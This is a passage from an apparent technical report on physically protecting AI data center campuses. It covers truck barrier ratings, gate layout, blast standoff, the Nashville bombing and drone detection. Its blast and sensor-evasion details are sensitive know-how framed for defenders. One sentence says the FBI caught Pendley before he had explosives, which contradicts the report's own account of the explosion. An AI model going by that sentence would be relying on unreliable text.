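A 6,800-kilogram truck has about 1.7 megajoules (MJ) of kinetic energy at 50 mph (22.4 meters per second) and 0.6 MJ at 30 mph. Speed matters more than mass because doubling the speed quadruples the energy, while doubling the mass only doubles it. The table applies the formula to the vehicles used in the main American crash test.

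| Test vehicle | Mass | Energy at 30 mph | Energy at 50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car (SC) | 1,100 kg | 0.10 MJ | 0.27 MJ |
| Full-size sedan (FS) | 2,100 kg | 0.19 MJ | 0.52 MJ |
| Pickup (PU) | 2,270 kg | 0.20 MJ | 0.57 MJ |
| Standard truck (M) | 6,800 kg | 0.61 MJ | 1.7 MJ |
| Cab-over truck (C7) | 7,200 kg | 0.65 MJ | 1.8 MJ |
| Heavy dump truck (H) | 29,500 kg | 2.7 MJ | 7.4 MJ |

A loaded dump truck at 30 mph carries more energy than the standard test truck at 50 mph, so a barrier rated for the test truck may not stop it. This matters for AI campuses because many are still adding buildings and have heavy construction trucks on site every day.

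The angle of impact also matters, because a barrier mainly has to absorb the part of the vehicle's motion directed straight at it. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, a truck drives alongside a barrier at 50 mph and then swerves into it from 18 meters away. About 77% of the truck's speed is directed at the barrier, so the impact has about 59% of the energy of a head-on crash at the same speed. A road that runs parallel to the fence is therefore safer than one that points at it.

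### Crash ratings and their limits

US barrier makers mostly use F2656, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Crash Testing of Vehicle Security Barriers* (2023), from one of the country's main standards bodies. It grew out of a State Department test from 1985. A laboratory drives a vehicle into the barrier and measures how far it gets. In the rating M50-P1, M is the standard truck, 50 is the nominal speed in miles per hour, and P1 is the penetration class:

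- P1: up to 1 meter
- P2: more than 1 meter and up to 7 meters
- P3: more than 7 meters and up to 30 meters

For trucks, the laboratory measures penetration to the front lower edge of the cargo bed, where a bomb would probably be, so the cab and engine can end up well past the barrier even in a P1 result. That may be acceptable if the asset is a data hall 60 meters away, but not if it is a transformer 2 meters behind the bollards.

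The international standard for vehicle barriers is ISO 22343, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first part, *Security and resilience* (2023), rates a barrier after a single impact by a driverless vehicle and covers penetration of up to 25 meters. An earlier ISO agreement, IWA 14, uses a longer rating code than the American standard. BNP Media's *Designed to Protect* (2023) gives V/7200[N2G]/80/90:1.0 as the counterpart of the American M50-P1 rating for a bollard. The numbers stand for a 7,200-kilogram truck, a speed of 80 kilometers an hour, an impact angle of 90 degrees and a penetration of 1 meter.

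These ratings are useful for comparing products, but each comes from one crash at one point on the barrier. ASTM warns that other points may respond differently, and that a rating does not show how the barrier will perform in the buyer's soil. Laboratories normally set the foundation in compacted crushed stone or gravel, so a buyer building on soft clay should ask for a test or a validated simulation in similar ground. The rated speed is also approximate. A barrier can earn M50 in a test at 47 mph, when the truck has about 12% less energy than at 50 mph.

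A barrier can also pass the test but stop working afterwards. The rating doesn't require a gate or wedge to operate after a crash, and a second vehicle might follow the first. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Design, Selection, and Application of Vehicle Security Barriers* (2025) advises owners to consider repair time and cost when they choose a barrier. It doesn't cover damage from explosions, which it describes as too variable to predict. Slow attacks are another gap, since ISO excludes slow encroachment and nudging, in which a driver pushes against the barrier at walking pace instead of hitting it at speed.

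Buyers should read the full test report where they can get it, because summarized results for similar barriers can differ widely. The Department of Defense's barrier manual describes a truck at 47 mph failing to penetrate a concrete planter, but an appendix lists a penetration of 9.5 meters for a planter hit with almost the same energy.

### From the public road to the final barrier

The US Department of Defense's *Entry Control Facilities Access Control Points* (2017), or UFC 4-022-01, describes how to lay out an entrance to a military base. Data center owners don't have to follow it, and a small site won't have room for the full layout, but the order of its parts makes sense for any busy gate.

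On the approach road, drivers slow down and sort themselves into lanes for cars, visitors and trucks. The road needs to be long enough for a morning queue, or trucks will back up onto the public highway. It also gives guards their first chance to notice something odd, such as a vehicle coming in through the exit lane.

**Turnaround for rejected vehicles.** Drivers who take a wrong turn or arrive on the wrong day should be able to turn around before the checkpoint, so that guards don't have to let them in to send them back. The Department of Defense recommends one turnaround before the identity check and another immediately after it. Even an entrance for cars needs a way to turn back a large articulated truck, because truck drivers will come to it by mistake.

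**Identity check.** Guards or machines check the driver, any passengers and the vehicle. A data center can also compare each delivery with a list of expected trucks, drivers and cargo that the supplier sent separately. Someone who hijacked the truck would have its papers but probably wouldn't look like the expected driver.

**Inspection.** Guards search some or all vehicles in an area beside the traffic lanes, preferably out of public view. An inspection generally takes two to five minutes. If 30 trucks arrive in an hour and each inspection takes four minutes, the total is 120 minutes, enough to keep two inspection bays busy for the whole hour. The site needs a third bay to keep the queue from growing whenever a search runs long.

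The **response zone** is the stretch of road between the last check and the final barrier. It is meant to give guards time to raise the barrier after a driver ignores them.

Every lane needs a **final barrier**, including exit lanes, because an attacker can drive in through them. Fixed barriers have to line the whole route from the site boundary to the final barrier, or a driver could leave the road and go around it. The Department of Defense limits gaps between fixed barriers to 0.9 meters where a vehicle could approach head-on and 1.2 meters where traffic runs alongside.

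### How much warning a barrier needs

The length of the response zone depends on how long it takes to close the road. Suppose a guard needs three seconds to recognize a threat and press the button, and the barrier needs two seconds to rise. A truck at a steady 50 mph travels about 112 meters in those five seconds, so the guard has to detect it at least that far from the barrier.

The Department of Defense normally adds another four seconds for signals that warn innocent drivers to stop, for a total of nine. It also tells designers to assume that the attacker's vehicle accelerates as quickly as a fast car, at 3.4 meters per second squared, and to consider several attack scenarios. In one, a driver refused at the identity check speeds off, starting at 25 mph. In another, the driver pretends to head for the turnaround at 10 mph and then accelerates. Guards are already watching that driver, so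 the designer may allow them one second to react instead of three.

| Situation | Time needed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 50 mph, no warning signals | 5 seconds | 112 meters |
| Steady 50 mph, with warning signals | 9 seconds | 201 meters |
| Refused driver accelerates from 25 mph | 9 seconds | 238 meters |
| Driver leaves the turnaround route at 10 mph | 7 seconds | 115 meters |

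Few sites have 238 meters of spare road, and a car that accelerated the whole way would reach the barrier at about 150 kilometers an hour. Bends solve both problems. On a flat curve, a vehicle starts to skid when its speed exceeds

*v* = √(*fgr*)

where *f* is the friction between tires and road, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 meters per second squared) and *r* is the radius of the bend. With a radius of 15 meters and friction of 0.6, the limit is 9.4 meters per second, or about 34 kilometers an hour. At that speed the 6,800-kilogram truck carries 0.3 MJ, less than a fifth of its energy at 50 mph, and it covers only 85 meters in nine seconds.

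That calculation is probably too optimistic. The 2009 manual gives 0.6 as the usual figure for a road in normal conditions and recommends 1.0 if the designer is unsure. The 2017 manual requires 1.0 for all threat calculations. At 1.0, the truck can take the same bend at 44 kilometers an hour and keeps about 29% of its energy. An attacker can choose a dry day and good tires, so the owner should plan for the higher speed.

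A bend limits speed only while the vehicle is in it. A fast car that left this one at 44 kilometers an hour could reach nearly 80 after 50 meters of straight road, so the last bend should be close to the barrier. Drivers who cut the corner follow a wider curve and can safely go faster, so designers also have to prevent that. Cars gain speed over a shorter distance downhill. In the 2009 manual's example, a car needs 91 meters of level road to get from about 40 to 98 kilometers an hour, but only 73 meters on a 5-degree slope. Speed humps make ordinary drivers slow down, but the Department of Defense doesn't count on them to slow an attacker.

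Sensors can detect a speeding or wrong-way vehicle and alert the guards earlier. The Department of Defense forbids letting sensors raise the barrier because a false alarm could kill someone, so a person has to press the button.

### Choosing a barrier

| Barrier | Suits | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bollards | Frontages where people need to walk through | Need strong foundations; cannot open for vehicles |
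| Wedges (steel plates that rise from the road) | Final barriers on busy lanes; many rise in one or two seconds in an emergency | Need drainage, power and maintenance; can injure people |
| Sliding crash gates | Wide entrances that stay shut most of the time | Some take 7 to 10 seconds to close in an emergency |
| Ditches | Long rural perimeters | Take up land; lose their shape without upkeep |
| Berms (banks of earth) | Extra protection behind a ditch | Can hide intruders on foot |
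| Double gates | Sites with little traffic that search every vehicle | Slow |

Retractable bollards look neat and suit entrances that vehicles use only occasionally. But the Department of Defense's 2017 manual advises against them as barriers that guards must raise in an emergency, and recommends wedges or nets instead. It bans tire shredders for that purpose because a truck can roll an unpredictable distance on flat tires.

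How well a barrier stops a vehicle depends heavily on its design. In crash tests, a 1,840-kilogram car traveling at 82 kilometers an hour broke the steel cable in a reinforced chain-link fence and went 7.9 meters past it. A sliding crash gate stopped trucks of about 6,800 kilograms with no penetration at 55 and 65 kilometers an hour, and with 1.7 meters of penetration at 89. The 2009 manual lists a row of concrete-filled steel posts that absorbed about 0.18 MJ. A row of similar posts joined by a steel rail absorbed about 1.5 MJ, roughly eight times as much, and cost $629 per post in 2007 prices, compared with $515 for the row without a rail.

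At that price, a row of posts 0.9 meters apart, joined by rails, around a 4-kilometer perimeter would have cost about $2.8 million. Owners rarely need that many posts, because woods, water and steep ground already stop trucks in some places. The Department of Defense calls it a poor use of money to install barriers where vehicles can't reach. It is also a mistake to put an expensive wedge barrier next to an ordinary chain-link fence, which a light car can drive through.

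Ditches are often the cheapest way to protect a long boundary. In British tests, V-shaped ditches at least 5 meters wide and 1.2 meters deep, with a very steep side, stopped the test vehicle. Builders should put the excavated soil on the protected side or remove it, because a heap on the outer side makes a ramp. A berm on the protected side strengthens the ditch, but guards then need cameras or a raised post to see behind it.

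Double gates, which security engineers call a sally port, work like an access control vestibule for vehicles. Guards search each truck between the two gates before letting it in. Because one gate is always closed, guards don't have to react in time to stop a vehicle, and the road doesn't need a long response zone. The gates also stop a second vehicle from following the first. At four minutes a search, however, one pair of gates can handle only 15 trucks an hour. A longer space between the gates could hold several trucks, but guards would have to check all of them before opening the second gate.

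### Distance against bombs

No barrier can keep a blast wave out, but the wave weakens quickly as it spreads. Engineers compare explosions of different sizes with the scaled distance, *Z*:

*Z* = *R* / *W*^(1/3)

*R* is the distance in meters and *W* is the mass of the charge in kilograms of TNT equivalent. Two explosions at the same scaled distance produce about the same peak pressure. Because the formula uses the cube root of the charge, a charge eight times as large produces about the same peak pressure at twice the distance. For example, 100 kilograms at 20 meters and 800 kilograms at 40 meters both have a scaled distance of about 4.3.

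Two charges at the same scaled distance can cause different damage. In this example, the pressure from the larger charge lasts about twice as long, so it gives a wall about twice the total push. A brittle window may break in either case, but a heavy wall that survives the shorter push might fail under the longer one. Engineers therefore check both the pressure and its duration.

Because the required distance grows with the cube root of the charge, small losses of distance matter. Halving the distance has the same effect as multiplying the charge by eight, so a barrier's penetration class is important. In the 2009 manual's worked example, a truck carries 500 kilograms of explosives toward a single-story reinforced concrete building. The building needs 95 meters of standoff distance to keep damage minimal, and the site has about 97. But the barrier lets the truck travel another 8 meters, which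 raises the requirement to 103 meters, more than the site has. A P1 barrier would let the truck travel at most 1 meter, and the building would just meet the requirement.

Standoff distance takes a lot of land. A square building 200 meters on a side covers 4 hectares. With 50 meters of standoff on every side, it needs a 9-hectare site, and with 100 meters it needs 16. Rural training campuses often have this much room. Part of the standoff area can hold ponds or storage yards, as long as unsearched vehicles cannot get in.

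The inspection area should be just as far from the data halls, because a bomber caught there may set off the bomb. The guards have much less protection. The 2017 manual says that protecting gatehouses and booths from a bomb at the gate is impractical, and it normally doesn't require it. Operators can reduce the risk to guards by searching trucks at a separate depot and bringing the goods to the campus in their own vehicles.

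Standoff distance protects against vehicles on the ground. A drone can fly explosives across that distance, though a small drone can carry far less than a truck.

### What a blast does to a data center

Windows usually break first, at pressures that leave most walls standing, and flying glass injures people far from the explosion. Data halls often have few windows, but offices, lobbies and control rooms have many. Laminated glass helps because a plastic layer holds the broken pieces together. The frame must also be strong, or the whole pane will fly into the room.

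The wall facing the explosion takes the greatest pressure because the blast wave reflects off it. Unreinforced brick and block tend to break into pieces, while reinforced concrete can bend and crack without breaking apart. If the blast destroys a column, the floors above may collapse even if the explosion did not damage them. Designers can reduce that risk by tying the structure together so neighboring columns can carry the load.

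Cooling equipment is more fragile than the building. Fans, coils and thin metal housings have to be open to the air, and many stand on the roof or in a yard near the fence. A blast can push through ventilation openings into the rooms behind them. A generator's engine block may survive the blast, but the generator won't run without its radiator, fuel line and control panel. A data hall with no visible damage could therefore lose power and cooling within minutes.

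FEMA 426, a manual from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency on protecting buildings from terrorist attacks, recommends keeping loading docks at least 50 feet (about 15 meters) from utility rooms and service entrances. It also recommends putting normal and emergency electrical panels as far apart as possible. On an AI campus, this might mean two generator yards on opposite sides of the building, so that one truck cannot disable both.

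The building's shape also affects the blast pressure on it. Inner corners and U-shaped courtyards trap the blast wave and raise the pressure, while plain outer walls let the wave pass. A freestanding wall can stop fragments and shield equipment close behind it, but it gives much less protection to a building farther back, because the wave passes over the top of the wall and spreads out again.

Barriers can add to the danger of an explosion by breaking up. In US Air Force tests in 2001, explosions threw pieces of concrete barriers toward the area behind them. Piling soil behind the concrete greatly reduced this debris, and so did keeping vehicles 10.7 meters from the barrier instead of 3. Lightweight concrete and sand-filled plastic barriers produced less debris, but neither stopped a 6,800-kilogram truck at 30 mph in later crash tests. A polymer-coated version of the lightweight concrete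 barrier did. Makers can therefore design barriers that both limit debris and stop trucks, but buyers should ask for evidence of each.

### The Nashville bombing

Early on December 25, 2020, a man parked a motorhome full of explosives on a public street in Nashville, Tennessee, beside an AT&T building that housed telephone and internet equipment. A recorded message from the vehicle warned people to leave, and police evacuated nearby homes. The bomb exploded at about 6:30 a.m., killing the man, injuring eight people and damaging dozens of buildings. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and intended to end his own life, and it found no link to terrorism.

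The AT&T building remained standing, but it lost grid power, and fire and water disabled the backup generators. Batteries kept the equipment running until around midday. Then phone and internet service failed across a large area, and emergency call centers in Tennessee, Kentucky and Alabama had trouble receiving 911 calls. Nashville's airport temporarily stopped flights.

Repairs were slow because the building was still dangerous. The fire started again and forced crews to leave. They later pumped about a meter of water out of the basement and drilled holes through the walls to connect power from outside. Restoring nearly all service took about three days.

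Stronger walls would have done little about most of this. The owner needed backup power that one fire could not disable, and a quick way to connect mobile generators. Data center owners can install weatherproof connection points on two sides of a building so crews don't have to drill into a damaged one. They can also keep switchgear and batteries out of basements, and give the pumps their own power supply. Firefighters will use a lot of water after any large explosion, so the plan should include drainage.

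Crash-rated barriers would not have helped either, unless they had closed the street, because the driver hit nothing and appeared only to have parked. Such cases are extremely rare, and the FBI caught Pendley before he had any real explosives, so the Nashville bombing is better evidence of how a communications building fails than of how often someone will attack one.

### What protection costs

Searching vehicles at the gate causes delays every day. A campus under construction may receive hundreds of trucks a day, and if 300 trucks each wait ten minutes, their drivers lose 50 hours in total. Managers will be tempted to wave familiar drivers through. A separate construction entrance, with a barrier between the building site and the finished halls, leaves guards with fewer trucks to search, so they can search each one thoroughly. It also keeps the heaviest vehicles away from barriers that may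 not be able to stop them.

Large trucks also limit how tight bends can be, because they need wide lanes to get around a corner, and a car can use that width to take a straighter line at higher speed. According to the Department of Defense's 2009 manual, rows of concrete blocks can limit the speed of cars only if trucks have another route. Replacement transformers are a harder problem because they arrive on very long trailers. The owner should plan a route with removable barriers before the first transformer fails.

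An emergency that brings fire engines to the site may also cut power to the gates. Owners must decide in advance whether each barrier stays up or goes down when it loses power. A barrier that stays up could keep firefighters out, while one that goes down could let in an attacker who cuts the power first. Two entrances, backup power and a manual release reduce both risks. The local fire department should practice with all of them and check that its largest engine can get around the bends.

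Movable barriers can kill people by accident. Sensors in the road can keep a wedge from rising under a vehicle, and signs, lights and trained operators reduce the risk further. According to GlobalSpec's summary of an ASTM safety practice, passers-by must also stay away from the moving parts. The 2009 manual cites manufacturers' figures showing a failure rate below 3% for well-maintained barriers, but doesn't make clear whether this is a percentage of barriers, days or operations.

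A barrier's accident risk depends heavily on how often it operates. If a barrier rises and falls 300 times a day, and one cycle in a million injures someone (both figures are illustrative), it would cause about two injuries in 20 years. If the chance of a ramming attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one in that period would be about 2%. A barrier that normally stays down, and that guards raise only for a daily test, would have a far lower accident risk, but it needs the long response zone. Where there is no room for one, double gates with a low speed limit may be safer.

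Sites too small for standoff distance have the fewest options. Many inference centers are in or near cities, where a public street may run a few meters from the wall. The owner can strengthen the wall on the street side, move generators and network connections to the far side of the building, and ask the city to remove parking or close a lane. These steps help somewhat, but none adds another 50 meters of distance. Keeping enough spare capacity elsewhere to serve the site's users may be cheaper than making the building survive a truck bomb at the curb.

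## Detecting drones

Ditches, bollards and standoff distance don't stop a drone, which at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers an hour) crosses 100 meters of open ground in five seconds. However, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), most drone flights near critical infrastructure are likely to be legal and to pose no threat to operations. Guards therefore have to detect a drone and also find out what it is doing.

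### What people do with drones near a site

Some drone operators only want pictures of a data center. *How a drone investigation uncovered pollution violations* (Simon, 2026) describes an investigation by the news organization Floodlight into DataOne's data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where state regulators imposed a $1.07 million fine over gas-powered generators that had no permit. Journalists are not a security threat, but similar footage would show a saboteur where the generators are, and a thermal camera can reveal which ones are running.

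Repeated flights can also reveal when patrols pass and how guards react to the drone. The documented cases come from sites other than data centers. *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that criminal organizations use drones to watch and evade US border officers. *NRC Records* (Moltzen, 2026) found that US nuclear facilities filed 67 reports of drones between February 2024 and March 2026. Five drones came within 100 feet (30 meters) of a reactor in Louisiana. At the Byron plant in Illinois, staff saw a drone at 11:10 p.m. on March 24, 2026, and guards and police saw two more an hour later. According to the NRC log, flights continued until 1:30 a.m. The log lists the case as unresolved, and the pilots may have been studying the guards or just flying as a hobby.

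A drone can carry radio equipment close enough to a building to reach wireless networks whose signals are too weak to use from outside the fence. CISA lists Wi-Fi hacking tools and portable jammers among possible payloads but describes no actual case. Such tools would have nothing to connect to on a network without wireless devices, such as the one the SL5 draft requires in its Red Zones, but wireless controls on pumps and chillers could still be exposed.

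Prisons have the most experience with objects dropped by drones. SecurityInfoWatch's *Drone Contraband Delivery at South Carolina Prison Leads to Federal Sentence* (2026) describes a man who tried to smuggle contraband into a prison by drone. At a data center, someone could use a drone to drop an object onto cooling equipment, deliver a tool to an insider while bypassing the entrance search, or carry out a stolen disk.

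Militaries have attacked data centers with drones. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex sites within a week, half of the company's data centers in Russia (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Two shut down completely, and the third was damaged. The first site hit reportedly housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI, but the company has not disclosed whether the attacks damaged any of them. Iranian drones had already hit data centers in the Gulf in March.

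### Radar and warning time

Radar transmits radio waves and measures the echoes from objects in the air. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the change in its frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding. The signal spreads out on the way to the drone, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Each trip weakens it with the square of the distance, so the strength of the echo follows

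*P* ∝ *σ* / *R*⁴

where *R* is the distance and *σ* is the target's reflecting area, which engineers call its radar cross-section. The radar needs a certain minimum echo, so its maximum range varies with the fourth root of *σ*.

Suppose a radar can detect a target with a reflecting area of 1 square meter at 10 kilometers. A small drone with a reflecting area of 0.01 square meters returns one hundredth of the echo at the same distance. Detection range varies with the fourth root of reflecting area, so the radar detects the drone at 10 kilometers divided by the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2 kilometers. The table shows how long each target would take to reach the radar from the distance at which it is detected if it flew straight there.

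| Reflecting area | Detection range | Warning at 20 m/s | Warning at 51 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 10 km | 500 seconds | 196 seconds |
| 0.1 m² | 5.6 km | 281 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 0.01 m² | 3.2 km | 158 seconds | 62 seconds |
| 0.001 m² | 1.8 km | 89 seconds | 35 seconds |

The lower speed is typical of a fast hobby drone, and the higher speed, 184 kilometers an hour, is typical of a propeller-driven one-way attack drone. A stronger transmitter adds little warning time, because doubling its power extends the detection range by only 19%. Detecting the small drone at the full 10 kilometers would take 100 times the power.

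These times assume that the radar has a clear view. Suppose its antenna is 10 meters above the ground and a data hall 20 meters high stands 200 meters away. A drone approaching from behind the hall at a height of 50 meters stays hidden until it is 800 meters from the radar, which leaves 40 seconds at the lower speed. Ridges and trees also hide drones. The owner can put the antenna on the roof or add a second radar on the other side of the hall.

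The turning blades of rooftop cooling fans produce moving echoes that can confuse radar. Birds confuse it even more often, since many reflect about as much as a small drone. Bard College's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019) notes that many radars use software to tell birds from drones. One method, micro-Doppler analysis, looks for the small frequency shifts that spinning propellers cause. Ernst's trade article *Drone Threat to Data Centers* considers it an improvement but warns that it adds cost and complexity. A radar that ignores stationary objects to avoid alarms from buildings may also ignore a drone that hovers to film.

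### Radio receivers and Remote ID

Many drones exchange radio signals with a controller on the ground, receiving commands and sending back video and their position. A radio-frequency receiver can pick up these signals without transmitting. The Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a guide to detection and privacy, explains that such systems compare a signal's frequency, bandwidth, power and timing with a library of known drones. With several antennas, they can also locate the signal's source. Unlike radar, they can locate the pilot as well as the drone, so police can go and talk to the pilot.

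The radio signal travels only one way, from the drone to the receiver, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. Cutting the transmitter's power to a quarter halves a receiver's range, whereas the drone's reflecting area has to shrink to a sixteenth to halve a radar's. In open country, a good receiver may therefore pick up an ordinary drone several kilometers away. In a city, Wi-Fi and other transmitters can drown out the signal. The receiver may also fail to recognize a drone that isn't in its library.

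Radio receivers can miss some drones. A pre-programmed drone follows a stored route and may not need to transmit at all. A fiber-guided drone receives commands and sends video through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind it. Other drones use the mobile phone network (LTE), so their signals resemble ordinary phone traffic. The Department of Defense describes LTE and fiber links as increasingly common. Radio detection alone is therefore much more reliable for finding careless hobbyists than prepared attackers.

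US Remote ID rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position and, with standard Remote ID, the position of the control station. The broadcasts use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a receiver may pick them up from a few hundred meters to a few kilometers away, depending on its antenna and any obstacles between it and the drone.

Remote ID receivers are cheaper than radar and need no guesswork about the type of aircraft, but they work only if the drone broadcasts accurate information. A malicious pilot can disable the broadcast, and someone with the right equipment can fake one. If radar detects a drone but the receiver picks up no signal, guards have a reason to look more closely. CISA warns that the pilot may have altered such a drone to avoid detection, though it may just be out of the receiver's range.

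### Cameras, thermal imagers and microphones

Cameras can show what a drone is carrying, but they need a clear line of sight and are less useful in fog or heavy rain. Their range depends on how many pixels the drone covers. For example, if a zoom lens spreads a 3-degree field of view over 1,920 pixels, a drone 35 centimeters wide covers only about four pixels at 3 kilometers and could easily be mistaken for a bird. If a guard needs 20 pixels to be sure it is a drone, it has to come within about 640 meters, which is 32 seconds away at 20 meters per second.

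The narrow view also makes the camera poor at searching the sky. At 3 kilometers it covers a strip less than 160 meters wide, so radar or a radio receiver usually has to aim it. A wider lens covers more sky but makes every drone smaller in the picture.

A thermal imager can find a drone at night because the drone's motors and battery are warmer than a clear sky. But these parts are small and hard to see against a warm roof or the exhaust from a cooling tower. Thermal imagers also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras, which makes distant drones harder to recognize.

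Microphones can detect drones by the sound of their motors and propellers, even in the dark and when the drone sends no radio signals. In open air, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a drone produces, for example, 80 decibels at 1 meter, its sound falls to the 40-decibel background of a quiet field at 100 meters. Beside cooling equipment that produces 60 decibels, it reaches the background level at only 10 meters. Software that recognizes the pitch of propellers can detect drones from somewhat farther away, but at a data center microphones are most useful along a quiet outer boundary. Even there, a range of 100 meters gives only five seconds of warning of a drone flying at 20 meters per second, unless the owner places the microphones well outside the fence.

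### Combining sensors

No sensor works against every drone, so larger sites combine several kinds. How much this helps depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. If two sensors each detect 90% of drones and their misses are independent, the system detects 99% of drones when either sensor can raise the alarm, but 81% when both must detect the drone.

- If an alarm from either sensor is enough, the system misses a drone only when both do. The chance of detection is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%.
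- If both sensors must agree, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Requiring two sensors to agree produces far fewer false alarms than accepting an alarm from either one. For example, if each sensor produces 20 false alarms a day, accepting either produces about 40. If the false alarms come at random times and the system requires both within the same minute, about 20 × 20/1,440 = 0.28 coincidences would remain each day, or two a week. Requiring both alarms to come from the same part of the sky would remove most of those. Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics uses a similar principle to filter out nuisance alarms on the ground.

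Sensors often fail together. Heavy rain weakens both cameras and many radars, and a bird can set off a radar and then be misidentified as a drone by image-analysis software. A fiber-guided drone is a bigger problem for a system that raises an alarm only when both radar and a radio receiver detect a drone. The radar may detect it 90% of the time, but the radio receiver never will, so the system will never raise an alarm. A system that needs a detection from only one of the two sensors would still catch it 90% of the time.

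A sensible compromise is to require more evidence for more disruptive responses. One sensor's alarm can be enough to turn a camera and alert a guard, because both take little effort and are easy to undo. Before evacuating a building, the operator should have a second kind of evidence, such as a clear image.

### Vendors' claims and independent tests

In an advisory on drone detection and the law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), DOJ, FCC and DHS (2020) report that the FAA observed "significant deviations between vendor claims and real world operation," including unwanted radio emissions and interference. The advisory gives no detection rates, so it isn't evidence that any particular product fails, but the agencies advise buyers to check performance independently.

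The National Urban Security Technology Laboratory (NUSTL), a federal laboratory, suggests that buyers ask vendors which drones are in the system's radio library, how its radar distinguishes drones from birds, and at what range it can reliably detect a small drone. The vendor's range figure describes ideal conditions, so the buyer also needs results from a site with similar buildings, noise and terrain. Ernst recommends testing shortlisted systems at the buyer's own site instead of relying on a demonstration that the vendor controls.

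The trial should include the drones that are hardest to detect. Suppose an owner arranges 60 flights. In 20, an ordinary drone broadcasts Remote ID. In another 20, the pilot controls the drone by radio but Remote ID is off. In the last 20, the drone follows a stored route without transmitting, as a careful attacker's drone would. The owner may need special permission for the last two groups. If the system detects all of the first 40 flights and 14 of the last 20, its overall detection rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%, but its rate for silent drones is only 70%.

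If a system detects 54 of 60 flights, its true detection rate for this mix of drones could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%. False alarms need a separate test, in which nobody flies a drone for two weeks and guards investigate every alarm. Even with no false alarms in those 14 days, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one every five days. Bird migration or a new cooling unit could raise it later, so the owner should repeat the test. The FAA's *UAS Detection Technical Considerations* warns airports that detection technology can quickly become obsolete and that the number of sensors required varies by site.

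Guards watching the sky are a poor substitute for detection equipment. At Three Mile Island in February 2026, a contract worker reported a drone 25 to 30 feet (about 8 to 9 meters) above the north end of the island. According to the NRC log, it stayed for four or five minutes, but the guards who responded never saw it. The site notified state police almost two hours after the sighting, and they did not see it either. Without a recording, nobody could establish what the worker had seen.

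Counts of drone flights deserve the same caution as detection rates. Ernst reports more than 13,000 unauthorized drone flights over power plants in 2024 but gives no source. Nuclear plants had only 67 reports in about two years. That doesn't disprove Ernst's figure, because nuclear plants are a small minority of power plants, but the gap is wide enough that a buyer should ask where the figure comes from.

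### From the first signal to a decision

After an alarm, staff have little time to decide what it means before the drone arrives. The small drone that radar detects at 3.2 kilometers would reach the site in 160 seconds if it flew straight there at 20 meters per second. The response times below are illustrative.

1. After 8 seconds, several radar echoes have formed a track, and the system raises an alarm.
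2. After 13 seconds, a camera has turned toward the drone, which is still a dot about four pixels wide.
3. After 33 seconds, a guard has checked for a Remote ID signal and compared the track with the day's list of expected flights.
4. After 63 seconds, a supervisor has decided what to do. The drone is 1.9 kilometers away and could arrive in 95 seconds.

If the supervisor requires a 20-pixel image and then takes 30 seconds to decide, only two seconds remain. At 51 meters per second, a drone with the same reflecting area would arrive one second before even the faster decision was made. An attack drone would probably be larger and so detectable from farther away. If its reflecting area were 0.1 square meters, 47 seconds would remain after the decision.

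Because there is so little time, the owner has to decide most of the response in advance. As soon as a track heads for the site, guards can call people in from the roof and yard, start recording and alert the police. Evacuating a data hall or moving work to another site should require stronger evidence, because frequent false alarms would make both too expensive.

Preparation also reduces the number of unexplained drone sightings. CISA recommends finding out about local hobby clubs, delivery routes and planned inspections of nearby power lines, and sharing flight schedules with neighbors. This matters most near cities. New York police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026).

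CISA's guide describes drone behavior that deserves attention, such as flying along the perimeter or from one sensitive asset to the next, hovering outside windows, and appearing whenever sensitive materials arrive. At an AI data center, a drone that appeared with every shipment of chips would be a clear example of the last. Covered lights and loose wires on a drone are also warning signs. A flyer from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) repeats the electricity industry's advice to assess such signs together, since any one of them may have an innocent explanation.

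If guards can see the pilot, they may be able to ask what the flight is for and whether it could avoid the site. CISA advises them to consult the police before deciding whether to approach. Guards have reason to keep away if the pilot is hiding in a parked vehicle or behaving aggressively.

Guards then add a harmless flight to their record of normal drone traffic. If a flight's purpose remains unclear, they record the details and watch for a pattern. If they suspect a crime, they report it to the police and tighten security around whatever the drone was inspecting.

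### What a private owner may use in the US

The 2020 advisory bases its legal analysis on what a sensor does with signals, regardless of how it is marketed. Radar, cameras, thermal imagers and microphones used to detect drones do not capture messages between a drone and its controller, so they are less likely to violate federal surveillance laws. But radar transmits, so it needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). An owner who puts up a sensor mast near an airport may have to notify the FAA. The advisory does not cover state and local laws, which may add limits.

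Radio receivers carry more legal risk, even though they transmit nothing. The Wiretap Act generally bans intercepting the content of electronic communications, which can include data that one machine sends another, but it has an exception for communications that the general public can readily access. The Pen/Trap Statute, which covers information other than content, such as a device's serial number, has no such exception. Police can get a court order under it during an investigation, but a private company can't.

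The Department of Defense's guide is more encouraging. It treats analyzing a signal's physical characteristics as lawful if the system does not intercept the contents, but says that private entities may use only passive detection and cannot use the Pen/Trap exceptions. A receiver that ignores the video and commands may therefore still pose a legal risk if it records a serial number. Owners should ask the vendor exactly what the receiver decodes and stores, and have a lawyer review the answer before switching the receiver on.

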